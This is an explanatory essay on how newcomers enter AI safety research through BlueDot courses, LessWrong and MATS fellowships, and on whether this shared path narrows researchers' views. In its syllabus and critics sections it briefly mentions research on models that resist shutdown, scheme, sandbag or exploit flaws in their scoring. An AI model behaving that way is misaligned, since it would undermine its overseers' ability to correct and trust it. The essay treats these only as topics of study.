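# Whether shared courses, forums and fellowships make AI safety researchers around the world think alike

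## How people around the world enter AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing goals their developers never intended. Much of the work is technical. Researchers try to train systems to act as their developers intend (alignment), examine what goes on inside neural networks (interpretability), test systems for dangerous abilities (evaluations), and design safeguards that would work even if a system were untrustworthy (control). Others work on governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions around AI. Their employers include AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The field is small; BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, estimates that only a few thousand people are working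 to make AI go well.

Most AI safety jobs are in a few hubs, places where the field's organisations and funders cluster, above all the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Newcomers live in many more countries, but they tend to enter the field through the same few steps. People in the field disagree about whether this common path leads newcomers to think alike.

### From a first course to a first job

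The entry route into AI safety research is the sequence of courses, reading, programmes and fellowships through which a newcomer becomes a researcher. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 forum guide, sets out the usual order. Dewi, a hypothetical newcomer who could follow it, writes payment software in Surabaya, Indonesia, and has started to worry about AI after watching some videos.

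Dewi begins with a BlueDot course. Most BlueDot students start with AGI Strategy (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and then specialise. The technical course, described in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each unit, Dewi reads and writes for two to three hours, then joins a facilitator and about eight other participants for a two-hour Zoom discussion. Groups meet across many time zones, so she can stay in Surabaya. BlueDot calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". That is its own description, though the *Roadmap* also puts BlueDot first.

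Around the same time, she starts reading LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers post arguments and early results and comment on one another's work. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit with an events campus in Berkeley, runs both. People can start reading the forums at different stages. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 account of how the field recruits, lists LessWrong both among the places where people first come across AI safety and among the communities that move them to consider working on it. Dewi may later write for the forums too, since the *Roadmap* counts both LessWrong posts and preprints as normal first products of a research programme.

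A newcomer needs practice with the models themselves before joining a research project. The *Roadmap* recommends ARENA, a one-month programming curriculum on neural networks and interpretability, which people take at an in-person bootcamp or work through alone online. Many mentors at later stages assume applicants know the material. ML4Good is a shorter alternative that runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people from the surrounding region. It teaches in English and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. In mid-2026 it had camps scheduled in Britain and France and expected to add one in East Asia.

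The next step is a project programme, in which a small team works on a research question under an experienced mentor. The *Roadmap* treats SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, as the default. SPAR is remote and part-time, lasts three months, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Mentees are unpaid, so Dewi keeps her job and does the research in the evenings. Her chance of getting in is about one in five if she applies to three to five projects, and she may need several rounds before she has a result worth publishing.

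The first step that requires her to leave home is a hub fellowship, a mentored research programme that lasts weeks or months and is held in a hub or run by organisations based there. These programmes pay participants and are much more competitive than the earlier steps. The *Roadmap* gives an acceptance rate of about 5% for the summer 2026 round of MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London. The AI company Anthropic chose 32 people from more than 2,000 applications for its autumn 2025 fellowship.

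A fellowship often leads straight to a job because many mentors work for the likely employers. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Only 123 people answered, and they were disproportionately engaged and successful, so the results mostly reflect the views of fellows who did well. Even so, connections and references rank close to skill, and a newcomer in Surabaya would find both hard to get without going to a hub.

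Some careers follow this path. One research manager in the London office of MATS left a physics doctorate, worked as a software engineer, took an introductory AI safety course in 2024 and an ML4Good camp in 2025, and then became a MATS fellow. Others skip steps, and the *Roadmap* advises people with several machine learning publications to apply directly for top fellowships or jobs. For everyone else, its author expects the career change to take a median of a year or more.

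### BlueDot and MATS

BlueDot's course began before BlueDot existed. In November 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo was talking to organisers at EA Cambridge, a group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They were discussing a local reading group where attendance was irregular, newcomers felt lost and experienced members learned little. Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum. EA Cambridge tried it in early 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world, partly to train them to teach later rounds. The summer 2021 round had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK. So from the start, people in many countries were using the same reading list, chosen largely by one researcher.

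According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact took its present name and form in 2022, when 400 people joined its first AI safety course, and moved to London the following year. It trained 3,500 people in 2024 and has now trained more than 10,000 in total, including those who took courses in governance and biosecurity. In 2026 it moved its headquarters to San Francisco. Most of its staff now work there or in London, but its courses are still online and open to applicants anywhere.

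MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, has grown from a similarly small base. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. By summer 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. For the following summer, MATS planned its largest cohort to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026*. MATS then moved to three cohorts a year, and the first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026.

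The next MATS cohort lasts twelve weeks from 19 January 2027. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work in Berkeley or London, and most have chosen Berkeley. MATS pays them $1,600 a week and covers travel and housing. Afterwards fellows can apply for an extension of six or twelve months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. MATS encourages fellows to spend the extension in one of its "alignment hubs" (Berkeley, London and Washington), so someone who arrives for twelve weeks may well stay for more than a year.

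For somebody like Dewi, visa rules matter as much as the stipend. MATS provides exchange-visitor visas for the United States. If she could not get one, she could probably work from the London office, but MATS offers no visa support there, so she would have to arrange permission to be in Britain herself. MATS also allows remote participation case by case, depending mainly on whether the mentor agrees.

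### Where participants live, and what that can tell

The clearest published figure on countries comes from Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR. SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 mentees across 55 countries, a wide reach for a programme of its size. But the mentees may have been concentrated in a few countries, since a round with 250 mentees in two countries and one or two in each of the others would produce the same total. SPAR is also remote, so its numbers do not show how many of those countries are still represented among people who go on to a hub fellowship or a job.

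No comparable count was found for BlueDot or MATS. BlueDot publishes totals. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis, reports 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers for the summer round, and groups applicants by education and by whether they were students. Its companion, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, covers gender and race. Neither analysis gives nationality or country of residence.

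Better figures would still measure only geographic spread, the range of countries in which researchers live or grew up. They would not measure variety of thought, meaning differences in the assumptions, questions, methods and conclusions that researchers bring. Spread may well produce variety, since people who grew up under different governments or trained in different university systems have different experiences. But researchers in ten countries could still share every assumption, and a single Berkeley office can contain people who disagree about nearly everything. Researchers may also agree on one question and differ on another. For example, two who both think AI systems could escape human control may disagree completely about whether mathematics or experiment is the way to prevent it.

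### Three ways a group can come to think alike

Suppose that researchers from many countries did turn out to hold much the same views. Three processes could account for it.

Three processes could explain why AI safety researchers hold similar views. In selection on entry, people who already hold the common views are more likely to apply or get in. In convergence, people's views move closer to those common in the hubs after they join. In departure, people who disagree or cannot move to a hub drop out. Selection on entry and departure are both selection effects, which means they can make a group look alike without anyone changing their mind.

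An invented example shows why we can't infer the cause from the result alone. Suppose thirty people are interested in AI safety, three in each of ten countries. In each country, one thinks the most serious danger is AI systems escaping human control ("escape"), and the other two think it is governments and companies using AI against the public ("abuse").

| Process | Who enters | What happens next | Who remains | Minds changed |
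|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on entry | The 10 "escape" people | Nothing | 10 "escape", 10 countries | 0 |
| Convergence | One person per country, drawn by lot: 3 "escape", 7 "abuse" | The 7 come round to "escape" | 10 "escape", 10 countries | 7 |
| Departure | All 30 | The 20 "abuse" people leave | 10 "escape", 10 countries | 0 |

In all three histories, the field ends up with ten people from ten countries who give the same answer, so a survey of those ten could not distinguish between the histories. To find out which one occurred, researchers would have to ask people for their views before they joined and again some years later, and also trace the unsuccessful applicants and the members who left.

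The histories have different consequences. If admissions or departures explain the table, twenty people still hold the "abuse" view, and the field could find them again by changing its admissions or by funding research outside the hubs. Neither measure would do much about convergence, where people change their views after entering the field, because new entrants would change theirs too. Convergence isn't necessarily bad. The seven may have accepted a good argument, or they may have picked up the opinion of the people who would later write their references. The table would look the same in either case.

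People who drop out of AI safety narrow the field's range of views only if they think differently from those who remain. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes applicants who stop trying after rejections, and others might drop out for practical reasons, such as the visa rules at MATS. Someone who leaves because no mentor will take on their question plausibly does think differently. For someone who stays in Surabaya to look after a parent, it depends on whether people with such ties, or people who live where visas are hard to get, tend to view AI differently.

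In practice all three processes could be at work at once, in proportions that differ from one programme to the next. People who argue about the field's variety of thought mostly take one of three positions:

- Shared courses, forums and hub fellowships bring distant researchers to the same assumptions, so that geographic spread adds little variety of thought.
- Common reading gives researchers a shared vocabulary and a shared list of problems, within which they go on disagreeing about things that matter.
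- Groups outside the hubs add questions, methods and priorities of their own, drawn from local institutions and experience, even when their members took the same courses.

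## The case that shared courses and forums make distant researchers think alike

Some people who work in or around AI safety worry that the field's common entry route produces common opinions. Most of them write about the field as a whole and say little about geography. Applied to researchers in many countries, their argument goes like this:

1. Newcomers in different countries begin with the same small body of reading.
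2. That reading takes a particular picture of AI for granted: AGI may arrive within years, and what matters most is preventing a catastrophe, above all one in which AI systems escape human control.
3. Established researchers, and the forums where they write, give a better hearing to newcomers who accept this picture.
4. Those newcomers stay in the field and become senior, and they choose the reading, the research topics and the grants for the people who come after them.
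5. Researchers in Surabaya, Lagos and Berkeley therefore end up working from the same assumptions, and geographic spread adds little variety of thought.

People who argue this way object that the reading has become a requirement for joining the field. Researchers tire of answering the same beginners' objections, such as why nobody could simply unplug a dangerous machine, so they wait until newcomers have absorbed the basic premises before taking them seriously. This would be sensible in physics, but AI safety is much younger and has fewer tested results, so the critics fear that a whole intake could learn the same mistake from the same text. They don't accuse anyone of bad faith, and some credit the early writers with raising the subject at all.

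### The BlueDot syllabus, unit by unit

BlueDot Impact's *Making AI go well* lists six units in BlueDot's technical course, which Dewi would take early on: the technical challenge, training safer models, detecting danger, understanding AI, minimising harm, and starting to contribute.

The main lesson of Unit 1, *Building AI safely is hard*, has nearly two hours of required material. It starts with what alignment means, then covers specification gaming, where a system meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the goal's purpose. Participants then read about recent models that exploited flaws in how they were scored, and about the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. The optional reading covers catastrophe more fully. It includes "What failure looks like" by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and two essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI systems might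 try to defeat humanity and how they could succeed. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), perhaps the field's best-known funder.

Unit 2 is about training. In *Feeding AI ‘good’ data*, participants study how developers can keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Teaching AI right from wrong*, they learn how companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and what problems that method has. The third lesson, *More safety techniques*, introduces research agendas. Its required items include *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which Google DeepMind explains how it hopes to prevent incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", and a list of recommended research directions from Anthropic. So when Dewi looks for a first project, she will be choosing partly from research agendas that two AI companies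 wrote.

In Unit 3, the required items in BlueDot Impact's *Evaluations* include a call for a proper science of testing and a paper on models that resist being switched off. The paper's title gives two possible explanations, self-preservation or merely ambiguous instructions, so the core reading includes the sceptical one. Later in the unit, in *How do AI companies test for safety?*, BlueDot assigns AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety practices. Participants can look more closely at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, but the options include no Chinese company. Those who pick Anthropic, *Option 1*, read its safety policy and two of its system cards, the company's own reports on what a model can do and how it behaved in tests.

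Unit 4 contains the most open disagreement. It introduces interpretability, and one of the four required items in the lesson *How does AI think?* is an article that calls the search for a mechanistic understanding of AI "misguided". At least three of the five optional items are also hostile or doubtful. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote one of them, arguing that interpretability will not reliably catch a deceptive AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety in Paris wrote another, arguing against almost every theory of how interpretability would help. A second lesson, *Interpretability in practice*, covers methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

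In Unit 5, participants assume that a model may be unsafe and ask how to use it anyway. *Assuming harm* covers AI control and filters on a model's inputs and outputs. *Building defences* has one reading each on coups, pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over their roles. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize a country. BlueDot thus covers the danger of powerful people turning AI against the public, but mostly in its most dramatic form, a coup. In Unit 6, participants choose a focus, write a one-page plan and look at fellowships and jobs to apply for.

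A few organisations supply much of this material. Not counting the lesson about Anthropic itself, the company produced at least eight of the required and optional items, alone or with partners. This is partly because companies have the largest models to study and so publish much of the research. As a result, newcomers learn what counts as a safety problem largely from people who build the systems.

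None of the titles in these lessons concerns bias, discrimination, privacy or lost jobs, and the closest to misinformation is an optional paper on political persuasion. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that researchers in the wider field also often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety or as no part of it, although anyone who defines the field as preventing harm from AI would have to include it. No title names a country or region outside the hubs either, so Dewi will have to work out for herself how the material relates to Indonesia. That omission is easy to defend in a technical course, because a flawed training method fails in the same way in Jakarta and in London.

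BlueDot Impact states its picture of AI more openly in its starter course, *AGI Strategy*, which is for people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan". Someone who doubts that AGI is coming would probably not apply, so some of the agreement among graduates must predate the course. In the current outline, the first unit is called "The Race to AGI" and the third covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. The fourth, on strategy, has a lesson for examining objections.

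BlueDot keeps rewriting its courses, so the claim that everybody reads the same thing weakens over time. The third unit outlined in *What future do you want?*, from an earlier version of the starter course, let participants choose among four dangers: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and infrastructure collapse. Those who chose power concentration read Forethought's work on coups and a summary of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. The alignment course has changed even more. In 2023, its unit on *Artificial General Intelligence* included "Intelligence explosion: evidence and import", a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and which did much to start the field. The current lesson on why safety is hard doesn't include the paper, and participants read about the misbehaviour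 of actual models instead. If a syllabus does shape what people think, two people who took the course in the same month in Lagos and Toronto might have more in common than two Londoners who took it three years apart.

### A discussion session

What people take from a reading also depends on what they do with it. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) sets out the meetings of that year's alignment course minute by minute. In the session "What is AI safety?", the group spends the first 15 minutes on questions from the reading. Participants then have five minutes to vote on six statements in a shared document, based on their gut response. The statements include the claims that transformative AI will arrive within 15 years, that AIs will compete with humans for resources, and that good AIs will protect us from bad ones.

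Next, participants pair off for ten minutes to find where their votes differ and which beliefs explain the difference. The whole group talks for another fifteen minutes, and then everyone writes down a takeaway, which can be an opinion they have changed or one they now hold more firmly. After a break, they teach one another case studies of AI systems that did something other than what their makers wanted.

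This exercise is unlikely to indoctrinate anyone, because the facilitator has no official answer to defend and participants commit to a position before anyone has argued with them. But BlueDot chose the six statements, so a participant who rejects all of them has still spent the time on what transformative AI will do, when they might have preferred to discuss what a ministry's benefits software is doing now. The facilitator can widen the agenda somewhat by adding two columns for the group's own questions.

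An exercise from the session before it leaves less room to question the premise. The facilitator announces that in 24 hours a secretive company will release an AI system that can do many remote jobs for a fraction of the cost of human workers. The group has to make a plan, and then learns that North Korea has stolen the system and is making threats with it. Participants may disagree about every step of the plan, but during the 45 minutes they have little reason to ask whether such a system is likely.

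Other organisers use the same format. A template for a textbook-based course, *Week 5*, has participants vote on statements about evaluations and then discuss where they differ. Several statements are critical of the field, for instance that red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) gives false confidence. Such sessions bring out real disagreements, but these are mostly about how to make advanced AI safe and seldom about whether that is the right problem.

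### How far the reading list travels

BlueDot's materials reach well beyond the people who enrol, because anyone can use the reading list without taking the course. One researcher who has no part in running training programmes reports that they and their colleagues send newcomers to the BlueDot curriculum far more often than to the course. The researcher thinks the curriculum has become the default first reading in AI safety.

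Local groups reuse the list too. TAISI, in Toronto, runs an eight-week fellowship and describes its curriculum as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, Dillan invited volunteers to work through BlueDot's starter course together.

AI Safety Collab does this on a larger scale. The network ENAIS (2025) runs the programme, which lets local groups offer a course without designing one. In the August to October 2025 round, each group signed up, copied an application form, advertised with ready-made materials and supplied facilitators if it could. ENAIS provided the curriculum, templates and facilitator training, and pooled facilitators so that groups with none could still take part. The course lasted eight weeks, with an optional four-week project. The governance track used BlueDot's material, and the technical track used the AI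 Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety.

A student in a city with no AI safety researchers can take a course with people they know and still read what students elsewhere are reading. But only 63% of participants in earlier rounds completed the course, and the syllabus probably didn't shape the views of those who stopped halfway.

The Atlas is a partial exception to the common list because its authors work in Paris and wrote their own text. It still covers much the same topics as BlueDot's course. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), for example, reviews the literature on evaluations, the subject of BlueDot's Unit 3, and discusses problems such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

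New courses also tend to draw on old ones. In a comment on *How educational courses help build fields*, someone planning a curriculum on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason, considered borrowing from past versions of the BlueDot course, a MATS reading list and MIRI's research guide. A student fellowship at MIT has its own list, but in *Week 4* its members should learn to explain two classic ideas and why they are central to worries about advanced AI. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Someone who starts from existing lists will naturally keep these ideas.

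Some newcomers start with something other than BlueDot's reading list. Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) introduces a university course with its own syllabus, built around measurement and scale. Doctoral students may come to the subject through a supervisor, and engineers through their employers. There is good evidence that organisers widely hand out the same reading list, but nobody seems to have counted how many working researchers, in the hubs or outside them, began with BlueDot's. The description "default first reading" is one person's impression.

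### Votes and membership on the forums

Newcomers who finish a course often go on to read, and later write for, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. These forums have no assigned reading, and readers' votes strongly affect which posts get noticed.

LessWrong readers can vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes on each add up to its score. A writer's karma is roughly the total score of their posts and comments. Users with high karma cast heavier votes than beginners, and any user can cast a strong vote, which counts for more than a normal one. The front page gives more prominence to recent posts with high scores, so a post that scores well early gets more readers and more chances to collect votes.

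Suppose twelve newcomers each give one point to a post about automated loan decisions in Indonesia, and four veterans each give eight points to a post that refines a well-known argument about deceptive AI. With these invented weights, the first post has 12 points and the second has 32, although three times as many people liked the first. The veterans earned their heavier votes by writing things that earlier readers liked. Posts that use concepts the veterans already know are certainly quicker for them to read and judge. If they favour such posts, the taste of earlier readers carries over to the next writers without anyone meaning to shut newcomers out.

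Posts with familiar assumptions may not earn more points. Weighted voting also keeps out spam and rewards people with a record of careful work, and veterans may well be bored by more posts on familiar themes. LessWrong lets readers vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, so a good argument for an unpopular view can still score well. Critics of the field's shared worldview have published their case on its own forums, where readers voted it up even as some marked their disagreement. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing the scores of posts that are similar in quality but differ in their assumptions.

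The Alignment Forum is more selective. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* sets out how a writer becomes a member:

1. The writer publishes work on alignment on LessWrong.
2. Existing members read it and form a view of the writer.
3. The writer becomes eligible after gaining "significant trust" from those members.

According to the moderators, working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for membership. A professor in São Paulo who has published several papers on the subject could be left out, while a student who has written good posts on LessWrong gets in. This gives existing members considerable influence over who joins, and they can only judge people whose work they have read. The same is true of many academic societies. Membership affects only who can write on the site, which anyone can read. A researcher who never joins can still publish papers, and may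 reach more people that way.

Some established academics stay away by choice. As Transformer recounts, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, warned on LessWrong that some of them conclude from the claims on the site that its users are confident beginners. In 2023 Krueger also listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

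### What the critics have observed

People who object to the reading expected of newcomers argue mainly from experience. They describe how researchers talk about outsiders, and they can point to at least one case in which a shared argument went unchallenged for too long. Ben Garfinkel examined the classic reasons for expecting a sudden leap in AI and found that they did not properly separate a leap to AGI from a later leap from AGI to something far more capable. The example helps the critics because the flawed argument was popular, but it also counts somewhat against them because Garfinkel worked on AI risk and had surely done the required reading.

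Another critic says that effective altruists in AI safety share a single AI-centred worldview, in which AGI is near and AI takeover is the event to plan for. The critic offers this as an impression from several years of meeting people in the field, and doesn't extend it to researchers outside effective altruism. The critic attributes the worldview largely to selection, because the people who feel the urgency most strongly are the most likely to join. Those people become senior, steer research and grants towards the problems they worry about, and attract others like themselves. Some newcomers then adopt the outlook too. On this account, the courses mostly bring together people who already share these beliefs, and do little to make views converge.

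In a more systematic study, as Princeton CITP describes it, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its "core sites": web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They contend that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into this one, and that its community-building and research reinforce each other. A newcomer abroad would use much the same forums and career advice, so the study makes it plausible that ideas spread through them. But the researchers didn't measure members' beliefs, and finding out whether a reader in Lagos ends up agreeing with one in Berkeley would take a different kind of study, with people in several countries.

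The article in Transformer is journalism based on interviews, funding figures and examples from research. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also a major funder of the field the article criticises. The article reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, and that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for training programmes such as MATS and ARENA. Funding could narrow opinion even without a shared reading list, since people tend to study what someone will fund. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues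 and reinvent existing methods.

Transformer also cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The paper compares this research to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers who hoped for a result read too much into what the animals did. It also notes that a small, overlapping set of authors from a close-knit community wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. Anyone could check that by counting names, so it is firmer evidence than an impression. But newcomers do encounter this kind of doubt, because BlueDot's required reading includes a paper on ambiguous instructions that raises a similar question about one of the field's more alarming findings.

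Most of what Transformer describes takes place in the hubs, where researchers and funders work in the same few buildings and are one another's friends, housemates and partners. Living like that may well lead people to agree. Dewi, however, goes back after each discussion to colleagues who talk about other things. If agreement grows mainly out of living and working together, distance ought to keep her from coming to agree in the same way, at least until she wins a fellowship. The argument holds in Surabaya only if reading and forums can produce agreement without the offices, friendships and salaries that help produce it in Berkeley.

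Shared courses might make researchers think somewhat more alike. BlueDot Impact scouts for promising participants during its course and introduces them to hiring managers and the people who run fellowships. Participants who hope for such an introduction have a reason to sound sensible to the facilitator, even if the session plan encourages them to explore differences. Nobody knows how many people hold back for that reason.

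Few graduates have written about the courses, and those who have liked them enough to do so. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer credits the unit on interpretability with changing what they work on. That is a real effect on their choice of topic, but a person can take up interpretability without sharing anyone's view of when AGI will arrive. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria most valued that the course treated AGI as a matter of strategy as well as technology, with incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity as the real drivers. They took up BlueDot's question about how to steer advanced AI, as the argument predicts. Their stress on institutions might have come from the syllabus or from working in Nigeria, and we can't tell which from a single account written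 after the course.

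## The case that common reading leaves room for real disagreement

People who defend the common reading list in AI safety argue that it doesn't make researchers all think alike, any more than learning that Lamarck was wrong about inheritance makes biologists all think alike. Newcomers who skip earlier work tend to repeat its mistakes, and two researchers can't argue usefully until they mean the same thing by their words. On this view, Dewi learns from her course what others have already tried, and she can still think they were wrong.

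### Mentors first, originality later

This defence comes partly from a dispute about how fast the field should grow. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by a leader of MATS, mentions an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building", which warned that growth would dilute the field's quality. Sceptics of training programmes feared that newcomers would bring in naive views. They also feared deference, which means adopting a view because respected people hold it, without assessing the reasons for it.

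MATS staff replied that the field fills up with overconfident beginners if newcomers learn nothing from experts, and gets stuck in its existing ideas if they only defer, so a programme has to guard against both. MATS therefore selects people partly for their ability to take in a mentor's understanding of the subject, and has rarely accepted anyone without a mentor, but it also wants fellows to examine their assumptions and argue with their peers. One commenter would put even more weight on mentors. They thought weak ideas spread partly because beginners rely on one another, and that anyone who believes the field has made progress should expect some people in it to be worth learning from.

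The plan works only if fellows actually argue. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, the MATS leader says that MATS has often run strategy workshops and reading groups, but that fellows were generally less interested in these than in its seminars. The leader would also bet that fellows now spend much more of their time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and considers this a good thing. Another commenter complained that half the fellows finishing a recent programme couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, a claim the MATS leader rejected. If it is even partly true, MATS can hardly be teaching everyone the same doctrine. But fellows who never discuss the premise may simply adopt it from the mentor whose project they join.

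Some researchers also entered the field without accepting its classic texts. One of them replied to a forum post that had called AI safety too homogeneous. This researcher had started work before reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, and had known about MIRI but disliked its approach. They brought different tools, chiefly a feel for numerical computing, where methods have to work despite small errors in the calculations. They came to think that the classic arguments needed some repair but weren't hard to fix. However, they had worked closely with others in the field from the beginning, so we can't know what they would have concluded alone.

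The post's author thought such people were rare. Another commenter disagreed, saying a majority of active researchers may know the views of Bostrom and Yudkowsky but accept only parts of them, and cited Paul Christiano and Stuart Russell, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, as examples. But all three dissenters were in the field before BlueDot's course began. They are good evidence that the field once had room for people with their own starting points, but weaker evidence about people who arrive through the course today.

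### What a shared vocabulary does

One survey shows how a lack of common terms can get in the way of an argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 AI experts, most of them academics outside AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried, and Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining them. But the lack of worry could also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who aren't worried have little reason to learn the terms.

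In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion towards all sentient beings, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Answers varied more than on any other statement in the poll, but some voters may have understood the statement differently. People who agreed tended to mean that the subject gets little attention given how much suffering there is, while people who disagreed tended to mean that it gets more attention than most of the public would give it. Both can be true, so an agreed definition of neglect might have resolved part of the disagreement and made clear what remained.

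### How MATS chooses its mentors

Fellows at MATS work in their mentors' areas, so a narrow set of mentors would produce a narrow set of graduates. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability. MATS had about 60 fellows and estimated that the field had roughly 500 technical researchers. It recognised that favouring one style of research could change the make-up of the field. In 2024 it decided to reduce the dominance of interpretability, support mentors in governance and bring in a board of advisors to help choose mentors.

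According to MATS, 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25 and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have room for 80.

1. MATS staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers.
2. The advisors scored applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in areas they knew. The median applicant had four reviewers.
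3. MATS generally accepted applicants whose average score was 7 or more.
4. It also took some with averages between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly in case the advisors had biases of their own. In neglected areas it paid special attention to reviewers who specialised in them.

The lower band matters for proposals that divide opinion. If one advisor gives an applicant 10 and another gives 3, the average of 6.5 misses the usual cut-off, but MATS can still accept the applicant for the sake of variety.

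Interpretability researchers made up 28% of the applicants and 18% of the mentors MATS accepted, and they supervised 23% of the fellows. Interpretability's share has clearly fallen from the earlier 52%, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because a presentation can involve interpretability without coming from an interpretability mentor. Another 31% of fellows worked on oversight and control, 22% on evaluations, 13% on the theory of how agents behave and cooperate, and 10% on governance.

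So MATS does not train everybody in one method, but its mentors may still share premises. MATS looked for advisors with experience in the "AI existential safety community", and it has judged mentors partly by how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk. Someone who considers catastrophe a distraction from present harms would be unlikely to advise MATS or mentor for it. The advisors' preferences also matter more as competition among prospective mentors grows. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026.

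### What researchers disagree about

The most recent figures on timelines and catastrophe come from a small summit for leaders in work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The organisers polled attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, with a low of 5% and a high of 95%.

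The leaders agreed more closely about dates. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and asked when it would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of answers about the automation of all jobs ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. The leaders' range is much narrower, though part of the gap between the surveys arises because automating every job is harder than automating 90% of roles, and because the AI researchers answered more than two years earlier.

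The leaders also disagreed about where resources should go. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for the danger of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of AI systems themselves taking over, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. So leaders weigh the "escape" and "abuse" dangers in the table of invented histories differently, although many evidently worry about both.

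One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, and had then recommended memos by prominent members that argued for more work on human takeovers. If attendees read the memos before they voted, some of their agreement might have formed only in the previous few weeks. An organiser accepted that the memos could have had some effect, but thought many attendees had answered before engaging with them, and pointed out that attendees soon decided by vote which memos got attention.

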